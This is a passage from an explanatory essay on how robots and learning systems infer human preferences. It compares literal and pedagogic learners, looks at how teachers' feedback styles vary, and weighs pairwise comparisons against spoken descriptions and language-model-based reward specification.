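Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that walking on the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes she isn't teaching, it lowers that probability to one third. If it assumes she is teaching, it lowers the probability to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. When she is only on her way to work, assuming that she is teaching makes the robot rule out something that may be true. The pragmatic learner in the shape game makes a similar inference about anything the teacher leaves out.

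Milli and Dragan call the two robots literal and pedagogic, and prove that one mismatch, a literal robot with a person who is teaching, does at least as well as the other, a pedagogic robot with a person who isn't. A person who is teaching adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, so the two do at least as well together as a literal robot and a person who isn't teaching. The literal robot is also the best possible match for a person who isn't teaching, so it does at least as well with her as a pedagogic robot would.

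They also tested both robots on data from 60 people who moved through grids where some colours cost points. Some played only for themselves, and others knew that a learner would study their route. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. Only 70% of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone playing for themselves. In simulations, that mix reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%.

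These were routes through a grid, and speech is more clearly meant to communicate. Someone may walk along the pavement without thinking of the robot, but someone who tells a robot "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" clearly wants it to know. This may be why pragmatic learners beat literal ones in both the shape game and the mushroom experiment. The warning applies more to what people don't say, because an owner probably means her remark to be useful but is much less likely to have thought about everything she left out.

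### Are teachers interchangeable?

People give feedback too differently for one set of numbers to describe them all. Some of the people who trained virtual dogs, for instance, rewarded every step onto the path, while others rewarded only steps towards the house. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, criticise earlier methods for assuming that all trainers give feedback in the same way. A learner that makes this assumption will give too much weight to a polite teacher's praise and may fail to use the information in a strict teacher's silence.

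Learning from many people can hide the problem. All three programs in the shape game did better with messages drawn from the whole collection than with messages from one teacher at a time. The neural network improved most, and Sumers and colleagues suggest that individual teachers' habits had led it to wrong inferences. A household robot has only one owner or a few, so it can't average away their habits.

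A learner could try to address this by estimating each teacher's style, as Loftin and colleagues' learner does for silence, but a more accurate model of people's behaviour doesn't always help it learn what they want. Milli and Dragan gave their pedagogic robot a more realistic model, in which people mix teaching with ordinary behaviour. The model predicted people's routes much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward function didn't improve.

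They also show with a small numerical example that better predictions of what people say can lead to worse guesses about what they want. In a version with robot owners, two of the three who don't care where the robot charges say "whatever" and one says "fine". Of the six who want it in the living room, four say "great" and two say "fine".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of indifferent owners expected to say "fine" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
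| Share of keen owners expected to say "fine" | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance that an owner who says "fine" is keen | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Model A has the shares exactly right, and Model B is wrong about keen owners. But Model B gives the better answer, because two of the three owners who said "fine" were keen. Both models assume that keen and indifferent owners are equally common, when keen owners are twice as common, and Model B's mistake about keen owners happens to offset this error. Researchers who want to know whether a feedback model works should therefore test both whether it predicts what people say and whether it recovers their preferences.

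### Why not just ask people to compare two options?

Given these complications, a designer might reasonably prefer to show people two options and ask which is better. The learner then knows what form the answer will take and doesn't have to interpret silence. People see both options at once, so it matters less if their standards have changed over time. Designers also commonly assume that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. A learner that interprets free speech has to guess the form of each remark, what it refers to and how widely it applies. The literal learner in the shape game did poorly even though it got many of these right. Milli and Dragan add that simpler robots may be better overall if people find them easier to teach.

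The main drawback of comparisons is the number of questions they require. A choice between two options can at best halve the possibilities, so distinguishing the 36 reward functions in the shape game could take six comparisons, even if the designer picks them perfectly and the teacher never makes a mistake. A teacher can describe most of the reward function in a sentence or two. Comparisons also give no information about features that are the same in both options.

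Comparisons don't seem to have a built-in advantage as training data either. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, other kinds of feedback matched or beat them, and descriptions generally did best and still worked well when the researchers added errors. But this isn't strong evidence for spoken descriptions, because the simulated teacher divided each task into 10,000 groups of similar situations and gave the average reward for each, which no person could do. The researchers acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect.

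People try to express complicated things even through a simple interface. Players in Sophie's Kitchen tried to give instructions with a slider meant for approval. Pressing a button to choose between two clips leaves less room for this, but people can still have instructions they need to give.

Designers can also let people talk and have a language model turn what they say into comparisons. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes one such system, EARS. Given a written description of what someone wants, a language model picks one behaviour from each pair, and the system learns a reward function from those choices. In nearly all the tests, this reward function was closer to the true one than a reward function written directly by a language model, although EARS needed many more calls to the model. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves from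 a known reward function, so they were probably clearer than an ordinary user's.

Several other systems have a language model write the reward function as code. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this works only if the code runs and reflects what the person meant. A computer can check whether the code runs, but only the person can confirm that it reflects what they meant. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues for training language models directly on the feedback's wording, because reducing a comment to one number discards most of its content. That approach may leave the owner no reward function to inspect, which would make it harder for her to find out what the model has learned incorrectly.

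Restricted feedback is still the right choice in some situations. A robot should obey a stop button without trying to infer what its owner meant. Comparisons are also useful for preferences that people find hard to put into words, such as how quickly a robot arm should move near them, and for setting a feature's weight once the learner has identified it as relevant. For example, an owner might say "Don't block the doorways" and then choose between a route that passes close to a door and one that takes a minute longer.
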